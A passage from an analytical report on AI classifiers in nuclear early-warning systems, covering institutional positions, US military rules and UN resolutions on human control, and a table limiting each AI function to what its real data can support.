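The strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, which killed more than 150 people, is a less clear case from the same war. Agahi cites it as an example of the dangers of relying on AI-generated assessments without checking the intelligence, but The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that investigators found two central failures, a missed note from an intelligence analyst and computer systems that did not communicate. On that account, people already had the information that should have prevented the strike, so it is better evidence of how a military can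 overlook its own warnings than of an error by a model.

More time would make every check more useful. Falcone and colleagues trace the time pressure to "launch under attack", the option of firing American missiles before enemy missiles arrive. Launching takes at least five of the roughly 30 minutes available, which leaves at most about 25 for everything else. They propose replacing this option with "decide under attack", in which the president could order a delayed strike and cancel it if the warning proved false. A classifier's false alarm would then be less dangerous. They acknowledge that an enemy might fake an attack convincingly and then cut communications before the president could cancel the strike. An assessor can't change nuclear policy, but should record how much time they assumed would be available when they approved the classifier.

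### Who wants what

US Strategic Command wants to use more AI while keeping people in charge. In GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*, the command's leader, Admiral Correll, predicts "a profound, possibly existential advantage" for the first nation to use AI fully and responsibly in sensing, analysis and command and control. Correll also wants AI to be integrated in a way that preserves human judgement and reduces the risk of miscalculation. According to Schuler, the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 similarly aims for an "AI-first" force, with AI supporting decisions from campaign planning to the execution of strikes.

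In a 2021 study published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, Hruby and Miller saw both benefits and risks in AI for nuclear warning. They called for research on low-risk technical approaches and fail-safe procedures, and for nuclear-armed states to declare what role people would keep. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation takes a similar view in Agahi's article of November 2026. Agahi sees a use for AI in detecting and verifying launches, provided that it supports human judgement rather than replacing it.

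The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) has focused on escalation. According to Agahi, SIPRI's 2025 paper on military AI and nuclear risk raises the concern that AI-generated assessments could influence decisions without accounting for important information or uncertainty. This would apply to a classifier whose score doesn't show how little evidence supports it. SIPRI (2026) reports that Chinese experts worry about AI weakening deterrence and intensifying escalation, even as China pursues similar technology.

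In 2023 the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, studied the subject in terms of confidence-building measures, which are steps states take to reassure one another. Agahi draws on that study for the idea of using AI to find faulty sensors. This is one of the better-supported uses, because real sensor failures occur and engineers can confirm their cause.

These organisations mostly discuss what people should decide and how states should reassure each other. None of them appears to have proposed a minimum standard for the data behind a warning model.

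### What military rules and UN resolutions require

American rules are strictest about the weapons themselves. The Pentagon's nuclear surety standards require positive measures to prevent accidental explosions, unauthorised or inadvertent launches, and loss of security. These standards would apply if a classifier could act on a weapon, but a false warning could mislead a president without violating any of them.

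The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapon systems comes closer to a rule about evidence. It requires that commanders be able to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force, and that developers test systems under realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt. The classifier is not a weapon, so the directive may not cover it. If it did, the team could test Question A realistically but would have to argue that simulated attacks were realistic enough for Question B.

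The Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, which apply more widely, call for systems to be traceable, including data sources that the department's own staff can audit. An auditor could trace every simulated attack to its author and still not know whether real attacks would resemble the simulations. Military and intelligence organisations also apply the principles unevenly. CNN found that they use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying what AI produces.

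In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action. That principle covers what happens after the decision, while a warning classifier would influence the decision itself. The act for fiscal year 2026 required the Pentagon to create a team to develop a common framework for assessing AI models. That framework could include data requirements for warning systems, although the act sets none.

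The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review goes further than the 2025 act because it also commits to keeping a human in the loop for actions critical to informing the president. A crew that repeats a classifier's output would arguably satisfy that wording.

International commitments are less specific. In 2024 the United States and China affirmed the importance of human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and Messmer suggests extending this to all nuclear-armed states. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications. It calls for human control and oversight of these systems, but it doesn't bind states, and the United States and Russia voted against it.

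None of these texts sets a standard for how complete or representative a warning model's data must be. A team could satisfy nearly all of them with a classifier trained only on simulated attacks if a person made the final decision. Civil aviation is stricter, since EASA sets data requirements and, for now, does not allow learned components in the most critical roles.

### A use for each function

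Without an official standard, the assessor can still limit each function to what its data support:

| Function | Real data available | Claim the data support | Defensible use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting real tracks from false ones | Thousands of launches a year and many more false events | Measured error rates for familiar missiles and backgrounds | Rank and flag tracks, but never delete them |
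| Detecting a single launch | Decades of launches, some from retired sensors | A miss rate below about 1% after 300 independent launches without a miss | Alert the crew and show the raw data |
| Counting missiles in a mass launch | Conventional barrages and single intercontinental tests | Good counts in barrages like those recorded | Show a range beside the raw detections, with a warning when the load is unfamiliar |
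| Finding faulty sensors | Recorded faults and normal readings | Measured error rates for known kinds of fault | Tell the crew which sensor to doubt, but leave its alerts on |
| Projecting impact points | Radar tracks of test flights | Accuracy of the ballistic calculation | Use hand-written physics |
| Flagging unusual activity | Years without a nuclear attack | How often flags occur in peacetime | Ask people to look, without changing the alert level |
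| Judging whether launches are a nuclear attack | No attacks, many harmless events | A rough false alarm rate and no real miss rate | Leave the judgement to people, with hand-written rules as an aid, and use trained models only in research and exercises |
| Starting a military response | None | None | Do not use a classifier |
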